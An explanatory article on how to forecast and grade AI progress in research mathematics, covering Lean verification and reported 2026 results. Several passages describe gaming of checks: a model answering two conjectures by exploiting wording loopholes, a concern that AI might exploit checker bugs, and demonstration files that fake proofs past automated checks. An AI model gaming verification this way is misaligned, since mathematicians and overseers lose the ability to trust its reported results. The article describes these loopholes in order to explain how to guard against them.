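# Forecasting when AI systems will produce trustworthy research-level mathematics

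## What counts as trustworthy research-level mathematics?

Research-level mathematics consists of new results of the kind that specialist journals publish, which excludes exercises and contest problems because their answers are already known. For several years forecasters have tried to predict when AI systems would produce such results reliably enough for mathematicians to depend on them, using competition scores, benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for comparing systems), expert surveys, prediction markets and bets. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists famous problems that AI systems settled in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture in July and the Riemann hypothesis in November, so many of those predictions are now ready to grade. Grading them requires agreement on what was predicted, and "AI does trustworthy research mathematics" could describe several different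 events.

### Conjectures, proofs and open problems

A proof is an argument that derives a statement from assumptions by logical steps. The most basic assumptions are axioms. Mathematicians build on them with lemmas, which Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) compares to bricks. Lemmas are minor statements that need their own proofs and together support the main result, the theorem.

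A conjecture is a precise statement that somebody has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved. A proof turns it into a theorem, and a single counterexample refutes it. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. In 1966 two mathematicians refuted this conjecture by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered in the literature. Problems are sometimes listed as open even though the literature already contains an answer. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of problems, which a public website now tracks. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 1980 that the site listed as open, although it was nearly identical to a question on the 2012 selection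 test for China's school olympiad team. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model described five of them as open although other people had already resolved them.

### One theorem in words and in Lean

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose and skip the steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof spells out every step in a programming language so that a computer can check it. Most of the recent formal proofs by AI systems use Lean, a proof language and checking program that Leonardo de Moura started. They also use Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that has over a million lines, according to the Lean website.

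Take the theorem that the sum of two even whole numbers is even, which a beginner's guide from the Berlin institute ZIB (2024) also uses. In words, the proof goes like this. If a and b are even, then a = s + s and b = t + t for some whole numbers s and t. So a + b = (s + t) + (s + t), which is again a whole number added to itself. Here is the same theorem in Lean:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
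    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨s + t, by omega⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement. In it, a and b are whole numbers (ℤ), `ha` and `hb` are the assumptions that each is even, and `Even (a + b)` is the claim. The proof follows the first `by`. The two `obtain` lines extract the s and t of the prose version from the assumptions. The last line gives s + t as the number whose double is a + b, and uses `omega`, a built-in routine for whole numbers, to check the arithmetic. Replacing `s + t` with `s + s` causes Lean to report an error.

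An author can also put the word `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean then checks only that the statement is well formed, and it marks the proof as missing. People use this to write down open problems for machines to solve. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, begun at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures that end in `sorry`. To solve one, a person or program replaces the `sorry` with a proof that passes Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking. The resulting file is a Lean certificate, which anyone can re-check.

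A checker is any procedure that decides whether an answer is right. Lean is one, as are a test suite for software and an expert reader for a prose proof. For a counterexample to Euler's conjecture, a calculator is enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of unsolved problems that uses this same kind of check. Each problem comes with a program that tests a proposed object, such as a solution to an equation. The program can confirm that an object works, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists.

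### Three tests of trust

A mathematical result can fail its users in three ways. The proof may contain an error. The result may answer a different question from the one people meant to ask. Or it may be correct and answer the intended question, but nobody understands it well enough to build on it.

Correctness is the most familiar part of trustworthiness. Checking a prose proof depends on readers. Feng and colleagues point out that only a handful of people in the world may be able to judge a given solution, and that review typically takes more than a year. Checking a proof in Lean removes most of that dependence, but a reviewer still has to rule out a few loopholes.

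Lean does much less to ensure statement fidelity, meaning that the formal statement matches the original problem. The kernel checks the proof against whatever statement the author supplies. In the 100-conjecture study, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra answered two questions by exploiting conditions missing from their wording. One version allowed a quantity a to be zero, in which case the equation imposed no real condition. Both answers have valid Lean certificates, but Khaitan and colleagues rightly refused to count either. Prose proofs have the same weakness. When Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, human graders were able to mark 200 of its candidate solutions and found 63 correct under some reading of the question, but only 13 under the intended one. Even careful human formalisers make mistakes. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have so far repaired 291 statements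 that did not match the source's intended meaning.

Understanding is harder to define. Terence Tao describes the stages that a solution has to pass through after it is found: checking, clear communication, digestion by other mathematicians, and finally a place in the field's standard theory. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) calls a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if it has passed formal verification. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a fair test of that view because, in Liu's account, it was released as a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines with a short explanatory note.

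In early 2026, the company Math Inc. used its own AI system to finish a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's theorem about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, which volunteers had worked on for almost two years. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the formal proof on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers wanted to understand the argument better and build a library that others could use. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) similarly distinguishes formalisation that makes an argument clear to people and machines from formalisation that merely produces code that verifies.

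Tao's standard is probably too strict for someone who only needs to know that a statement is true. Correctness and fidelity are enough for that person, but a mathematician who wants to extend the method also needs digestion. The choice of standard affects the forecast date, because a system can achieve correctness and fidelity on the day it is released, while people need time to digest its results.

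### A ladder of milestones

A result can pass all three tests and still be trivial. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists novelty and significance among the things a checked proof does not establish. Forecasts therefore also need a scale of difficulty and importance. The five levels below cover most of what people have tried to predict.

| Milestone | What the AI system does | Who or what judges success |
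|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | Solves a puzzle whose answer the organisers know | Markers with a scoring scheme |
| Routine lemma | Proves a supporting statement from current research | Specialist referees, or Lean |
| Minor open problem | Answers a question that few people have worked on | Lean or a specialist for the proof; a literature search for novelty |
| Famous open problem | Settles a question that many have tried and failed to answer | Lean and specialists for the proof; the wider field for its importance |
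| New theory | Supplies definitions and questions that others adopt | The mathematical community, over years |

Even for contest problems, the lowest rung, there is room to dispute who should judge the proofs. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Liu notes that the olympiad certified Google DeepMind's score, whereas former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs. The scores also settled little about research, because olympiad problems are "puzzles with known answers, not open questions", as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts it. Contest organisers keep to a fixed syllabus and guarantee that a solution exists, but a research problem has no such guarantee, and the standard axioms may not be enough to decide it.

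In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from their own unpublished work as a test for AI systems. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger projects, and each had a human proof of about five pages or less. For the follow-up, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 expert referees. At least two referees read each AI solution, and the organisers then rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Only the top two grades counted as a pass.

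The line between a minor open problem and a famous one is a matter of opinion, so the published scales define it by how mathematicians respond to a problem or result. Epoch AI calls a problem "moderately interesting" if it is at least ten years old and two independent teams have worked on it, and calls a result a "breakthrough" if the median mathematician would want to hear about it even if it were outside their own area. Feng and colleagues use levels from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark of generational importance), and tie level 3 to publication in the top five general journals. They insist that only experts in the domain can assign a level. Fame is a poor substitute for that judgement. The Jacobian conjecture is famous, but the AI counterexample covers dimensions three and up, and Liu says experts mostly care about dimension two.

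There is no test yet of whether an AI system can develop new theory. Before Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had to invent equations for how they change. The *First Proof* organisers give this example, and they consider developing new theory at least as important as proving things. As of June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues had no concrete proposal for measuring it in an AI system.

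The order of the levels reflects human experience, and an AI system may not reach them in that order. For example, a one-line counterexample can disprove a famous conjecture, while the proof of an obscure lemma can take eight pages.

### How many blanks a forecast has to fill

Tao's essay offers a useful way to expose vague predictions. Its "AI Capability Conjecture" uses the word "some" wherever a forecaster would have to be specific. The conjecture is that at some point soon, some AI tools will do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, under some amount of human supervision, with some success rate and to some standard of correctness and quality. Replacing each "some" with specifics can produce very different forecasts. One version comes true if a company's unreleased model solves a single famous problem after thousands of attempts at an undisclosed cost, while a stricter version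 requires that a student with an ordinary subscription can get most of the lemmas in a thesis proved on the first try. Tao's own 2023 forecast, that AI would be a "trustworthy co-author" by 2026, left several of these details unspecified.

The second *First Proof* batch provides a nearly complete set of entries. The tools were systems built on models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Each system received the ten problems and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no human supervision. The problems came from fields ranging from computability theory to von Neumann algebras, and each had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers set no limit on computing but recorded its cost, and the referees' grades determined the quality. Only the success rate was left to forecast.

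Company announcements rarely give this much detail. Tao complains that developers publicise successes but not failures, and that they often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the extent of human help. Readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing the number of attempts.

### Resolution criteria and scoring rules

A gradable forecast is a probability assigned in advance to a definite event, and the resolution criterion is the rule that decides whether the event counts as having happened. Small changes to that rule can change the result. For example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra scored 13 successes on the original list of 100 conjectures. Eight of the 100 had been solved before the model stated its probabilities, two of them by the model itself, and excluding those eight leaves 11 successes out of 92. Also excluding two answers that exploited bad wording and three questions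 with no clear true-or-false meaning leaves 9 out of 87.

The choice of judge can matter just as much. In August 2026, a mathematician working with Claude announced a construction that answers a 1947 question about whether the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure. A Lean proof of a statement already in *Formal Conjectures* then confirmed it. In November, Liu still reported that experts found the construction plausible while scrutiny continued. By then, a forecasting question would have resolved yes if it required a Lean certificate, but stayed open if it required expert consensus.

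Once the outcome is in, a scoring rule turns the probability into a grade. Write p for the stated probability that the event happens, and set the outcome to 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − outcome)². The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower is better for both. Suppose four people forecast whether AI will settle a certain open problem by the end of the year:

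| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

If the problem is solved, a forecast of 1% does only a little worse than a forecast of 10% on the Brier score, but twice as badly on the logarithmic score. A forecast of 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. The logarithmic rule therefore suits people who think that calling something impossible is the worst mistake a forecaster can make.

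Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. The same calculation for the logarithmic score also gives p = q.

Khaitan and colleagues applied the Brier score to the model's forecasts of its own success. On the 87 valid problems, its average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by saying 50% every time. Saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09, though nobody knew that beforehand. The experiment put the model at a disadvantage by asking for problems with at least a 50% chance of success, which ruled out low forecasts. The forecasts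 still ranked the problems better than chance, with a randomly chosen success having a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time.

Somebody who gives 10% to an event that then happens may have been unlucky, and only a long series of forecasts can separate bad luck from bad judgement. Such a series is hard to get in mathematics because problems tend to be resolved together. In the same study, one argument resolved two linked problems and another resolved three, and a stronger model can change the odds on hundreds of problems at once. Thirty forecasts about thirty conjectures may therefore contain only a few independent tests of the forecaster.

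## What has AI proved so far?

As of April 2026, no AI system had settled a famous open problem. Quanta Magazine reported at the time that some AI results were good enough for professional journals but none was a major breakthrough. One of the better results came in October 2025, when Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to answer a question from 1983 about whether a certain optimisation method always converges to the lowest value. ChatGPT kept giving wrong proofs, but Ryu checked each one and fed the correct steps back in. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version. The full proof took a few more days.

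Between May and December, AI systems settled problems that had been open for decades, one of them since 1859. Forecasters can now score their predictions against these results, though the results differ a lot in how much human help they needed and how much of the original question they answer.

### From unit distances to the Jacobian conjecture

OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an AI system had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row with unit gaps gives n − 1 such pairs. Erdős knew that some grids give slightly more, and he conjectured that no arrangement gives many more. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs should stay below n^1.01 once n is large enough. The disproof shows that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arrangements with more pairs than n raised to that exponent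 for infinitely many values of n.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time a large language model resolved a "somewhat famous" problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the disproof as AI-generated and says it turned up during the evaluation of an unreleased model. Mathematicians have already built on it. OpenAI lists five follow-up papers, one of which disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, a prediction that any finite set of numbers must have either very many different sums or very many different products. This follow-up work is good evidence that people understood the argument, and most of the later results don't yet have such evidence.

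Adamczewski and Bloom record in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions on 19 July and credited its discovery to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new point using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. This is easy to prove in one dimension, because a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line. Adding coordinates that the counterexample map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension.

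An explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to check, since a computer can expand the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. It is much harder to tell how much the model contributed to the discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that without published prompts, nobody can rule out that a skilled user steered the search. A forecast that AI would help refute the conjecture clearly came true in July, but it is hard to grade a forecast that AI would do so unaided.

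More disproofs followed within days. The Algorithmic Bridge's account of AI's progress that month lists two of them: the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture on 23 July and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture on 30 July. At the end of July it was reasonable to suspect that AI systems were mainly good at finding counterexamples.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, several of which were not counterexamples. One of these concerns a set of dots in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. With enough dots, there must be a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. The model proved that the number of dots needed grows faster than any exponential function of k, which answers another of Erdős's questions. A second result gives the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex shape whose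 centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.

The model also constructed a non-sofic group. A group is an abstract system of symmetries, and it is sofic if shuffles of finitely many objects can imitate it as closely as desired. Nobody had known whether a non-sofic group existed. Other results disproved a conjecture of Alain Connes about groups and their associated algebras, and showed that a lattice problem related to post-quantum cryptography is hard to solve even approximately.

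Some of the ten results are partial. OpenAI says each one "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing problem. For example, the model proved that any arithmetic formula for the permanent, a relative of the determinant, must have size at least about n⁴/log n. Specialists expect the minimum size to grow faster than any power of n, but that central question is still open.

OpenAI says its system generated the mathematical arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with help from the same model, which also wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. It is less clear how the company chose the problems and what it counted as an attempt.

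Accounts of the cost differ by a factor of ten. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about software and AI, took OpenAI to mean less than $2,000 for each result. OpenAI put the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. OpenAI's wording most naturally means $2,000 for all ten results, or about $200 each. The figure is based on the public prices of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is not what OpenAI paid to run Astra. It covers only the search for solutions, not the writing or the formalisation.

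The larger gap is the missing data on failures. Willison points out that OpenAI did not report how many problems it spent money on without finding a solution. According to a comment at Understanding AI, OpenAI's Noam Brown mentioned unsuccessful attempts on other problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The same comment puts the success rate at 1% to 5% at most. That figure is a guess with no data behind it, and the August release does not include enough information to make a better estimate.

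### Navier–Stokes, twice

AI solved one of the Millennium problems the next month. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. In September OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof, with a Lean formalisation, that the speed can become infinite when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) stress this condition in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, because the proof did not settle what happens without an external force.

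The Clay Institute nevertheless said that the problem was apparently settled and that evaluating the proof and assigning credit would take time. Its official formulation accepts a blow-up with a smooth force as an answer. A forecasting question tied to Clay's wording would therefore probably resolve yes based on the September proof, while a question about unforced fluids would not.

The speed was as surprising as the result. OpenAI states in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that it began training the model on 28 August and that the model had since resolved Navier–Stokes and more than 100 other long-standing problems. A forecaster who knew every public model in August would have had less than four weeks' warning.

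Williams links to an earlier report in the same newsletter that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on this proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, mention swarms of 10,000 agents in OpenAI's earlier work. The cost of a famous result in 2026 therefore ranged from a few hundred dollars to at least a few million.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were working on a rival to OpenAI's proof, and Williams reports that OpenAI drew criticism for allegedly bullying them. On 20 November the two announced a Navier–Stokes solution stronger than OpenAI's. Williams credits it to the two mathematicians, but credits Claude alongside Alpöge for the other proof announced that day. Anyone scoring a forecast about AI should be careful about counting the stronger Navier–Stokes result without knowing what part a model played in it.

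### The release of 6 October

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. Mathematicians call the event "The Drop". Williams counts 706 significant results, while most other accounts use 372. A forecast of how many open problems AI will solve by a certain date could easily be off by a factor of two because of the choice of count alone.

One of the number theory results is a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which can be pictured as a point on a plane, and returns another. The points where it returns zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin sliver that narrows further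 up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8, which clears a quarter of the strip. The proof is 199 pages long and has a Lean certificate. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

Another paper, 62 pages long, argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions. The paper depends on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those results when Leech and colleagues wrote about it four days later, so it is weaker evidence than the result on the zeta function.

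Computer scientists were hit just as hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picks out several results:

- The Unique Games Conjecture is true. It implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives is as hard as the hardest puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. This proof has a Lean certificate.
- L = BPL. A computer with very little memory cannot decide more questions by flipping coins than it can without them.
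- The Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, needs slightly fewer than the order of n log n steps, which had been a barrier since the 1960s. The improvement is so small that Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy it soon.
- A quantum computer can carry out any operation on n quantum bits efficiently if it can consult a suitable source of classical answers. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed this question in 2007, and most specialists expected the opposite answer.

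The last of these is useful evidence against the idea that the model only confirms what experts already believe. The release also provides some evidence of originality. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used for years, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems and called the solutions "deeply creative". They applied a human technique in new ways, as many good papers by people do.

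*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results in its October release came from one prompt to one agent. If so, the release is much stronger evidence of autonomy than the summer's announcements. However, outsiders can inspect the prompts for only ten of the results, and OpenAI says its standard procedure did not produce the zeta function result.

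### Success rates and costs

In October, OpenAI also disclosed for the first time how many problems it had tried. It gave the model about 4,000, and the model produced results on 372, or 9.3%. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried.

Whether 6% is a high success rate depends on how the problems were chosen. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 problems as major open problems, and note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a success rate of 45%, probably on a very different selection. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget and no human help, and the best system solved 3%. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better mathematical constructions by rewriting programs, improved on the best known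 answer in 23 of 67 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. Quanta Magazine describes those improvements as small, so AlphaEvolve's higher rate does not mean it was better at mathematics than the later systems.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. A buyer who wants a solution also has to pay for the attempts that fail. OpenAI has not said what those cost, but suppose each used as much computing as the average success. The 4,000 attempts would then come to between $400,000 and $4 million, with these consequences:

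| Total cost divided by | Cost of each |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 attempts | $100 to $1,000 |
| 372 results of any kind | $1,100 to $11,000 |
| About 234 claimed full solutions | $1,700 to $17,000 |

Failed attempts may well run longer than successful ones, because the model has no proof to stop at, and the table excludes the cost of training the model. Even so, the highest figure is less than a postdoctoral researcher in the United States earns in six months, and most of these problems had been open for far longer than six months.

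### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that all the zeros in the strip lie on the centre line. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had proved it while working with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) specifies that Alpöge used internal Claude models. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, the October result limits the error in predicting how many primes there are below 10²⁴ to about 10²¹, and the full hypothesis reduces that limit to about 10¹².

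By the day after the announcement, independent mathematicians had run Alpöge's 17-million-line Lean file through several proof checkers, which confirmed that every step is valid. For forecasting purposes, the hypothesis is proved. People have barely begun to read the proof, and Williams writes that because it is so long and rough, no one can tell yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

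How much credit AI deserves is less clear. Alpöge is a professional number theorist, so the proof he found with Claude is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than a proof from a single prompt would be. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a 900-page draft proof without AI assistance and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that proof a few hours after Alpöge announced his, and mathematicians are still checking it. If Masullo's proof is correct, proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 depended less on AI than the headlines suggested, although a forecasting question about whether AI would help prove it by the end of the year resolves the same way.

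### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

On 4 December OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing. A stricter comparison also forbids creases, so that calculus carries over from one space to the other. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under the looser comparison also matches it under the stricter one. A smooth space that matches a sphere only under the looser comparison is called an exotic sphere, and John Milnor found examples in seven dimensions in 1956. Stephen Smale settled the version of the conjecture that uses only the looser comparison in dimensions five and up in 1961, Michael Freedman in dimension four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman in dimension three in 2002–2003, according to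 Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). The smooth question in dimension four remained open.

OpenAI's model found an exotic four-dimensional sphere, and Lean accepted the proof. One such sphere is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes this result from the broader claims in the papers, such as that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

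The papers reach the result by two routes, only one of which has a Lean proof. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich invented to tell four-dimensional spaces apart. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the programme had succeeded and invited others to try formalising this route with their own AI systems. So humans contributed a good part of the theory, even if no mathematician guided the model while it worked. Forecasters assessing whether AI can do without people should give that some weight, because the supply of half-finished human programmes is large but limited.

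### How many famous problems?

A list of striking results is a poor measure of progress because it depends on what the person making it finds striking. djbinder tried to do better by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then checking when each was resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months up to the start of December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. The count was published on 2 December, so it omits the exotic spheres result, which came two days later.

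djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI systems mostly find counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues arrive at nearly the same share for the October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. The two counts probably overlap a great deal, so the second adds only a little support. Still, the run of disproofs in July now looks like a feature of that month and not of the technology.

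The jump from four a year to 32 in six months is so large that no reasonable change of method would remove it. But the ranking misses some things, which affects what the number means.

Mentions measure how useful a problem's name is to people writing papers. The Riemann hypothesis gets many mentions partly because many theorems assume it. A question that matters enormously to forty specialists gets very few, as do recent or unnamed questions. Large fields also publish more papers than small ones, so their problems rank higher.

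A named problem can also cover several questions. The Jacobian conjecture is false, but the July result did not cover its two-dimensional case, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needed an external force. A count that marks each named problem as open or resolved cannot record these distinctions, or partial progress, which made up more than a quarter of the October results.

Other rankings avoid some of these problems but have different ones. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more, based on its place in its field, its reach into other fields and its fame. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of those 500 in the October release. Pairwise comparison can rank an obscure but central question highly, but it relies on AI models' judgment, and ProofAtlas warns that the list is not an expert consensus. Epoch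 AI asks mathematicians instead, which is slower and covers far fewer problems.

All three approaches can rank only questions that somebody has already stated precisely, so the 32 do not include the development of new theory. The list by djbinder is good for scoring forecasts about famous problems, because forecasters were usually asked about those, but it does not show that AI has done a third of mathematics.

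## How far can an AI-made proof be trusted?

Few people have read the AI proofs of 2026 in full, so anyone scoring forecasts about them depends heavily on Lean certificates. A certificate is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, as long as somebody has run the right checks on it. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. Lean has no bearing on whether the result is new or who deserves credit for it.

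### What a Lean certificate guarantees

Lean stores a proof as one long expression made of axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel checks that each step in this expression follows the rules of Lean's logic. The rest of Lean helps people and AI systems write such expressions, and it doesn't have to be reliable. The `omega` routine in the even-numbers example could have a bug, for instance, but the kernel checks its output and would reject a bad step. A user of the theorem therefore has to trust the kernel but not the AI system that wrote the proof.

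The user also has to trust Lean's logic, which is a form of type theory, while most mathematicians learn set theory as their foundation. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates between set theory, with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets, and a type theory closely related to Lean's. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore very probably mean a contradiction in this slightly strengthened set theory, which few mathematicians expect.

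A proof can pass Lean's kernel and still depend on something its author assumed, because Lean lets authors declare anything as an axiom. If a file declares as an axiom that 2 + 2 = 5, Lean will accept proofs that use it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs at most three. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection, and `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal. The list also reveals unfinished steps marked with `sorry`, which Lean treats as an axiom that proves anything.

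Lean files can also run programs while they compile, and such a program can insert a theorem without having the kernel check it. A reviewer can catch this by replaying the compiled files, which passes every theorem and definition through the kernel again.

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven tiny files to test which check catches which trick. All seven compile, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and in another, 1 counts as a prime number. The axiom list exposed two of the fakes, and a replay exposed one that had skipped the kernel. The other three used altered definitions or types and passed every automated check, including a separate kernel written in Rust, so only someone who reads the definitions would notice the problem.

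The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious ones for many years. In 2026, AI models became good at looking for them, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug when it couldn't find a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked.

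The usual defence is to export the proof as plain data and run it through checkers that other people have written in other programming languages, since two separate programs are unlikely to share a bug. By early December 2026, a public comparison site listed 36 checkers. Breitner also created con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. If con-leche accepts a proof, the remaining doubts are about set theory and the hardware and software that run the checker, and they are far smaller than the doubts about any long proof in prose.

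### A theorem that compiles and means too little

Suppose somebody asks an AI system to prove that there are infinitely many primes. In other words, for every number n there should be a prime larger than n. The system returns this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The proof is valid and needs no extra axioms, so every checker should accept it. But the arrow means "if … then", so the theorem is only that some number p is prime if it is larger than n. The proof chooses p = 0, which is never larger than n, so the theorem holds whether or not 0 is prime. The intended statement has `n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`, where `∧` means "and". With that change, the proof fails and a different one is needed.

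Misstatements that make a theorem false are less dangerous than those that make it easier to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody will be able to prove it. A finished proof therefore rules out any misstatement that would make the theorem false, but it can't rule out one that makes the theorem easier.

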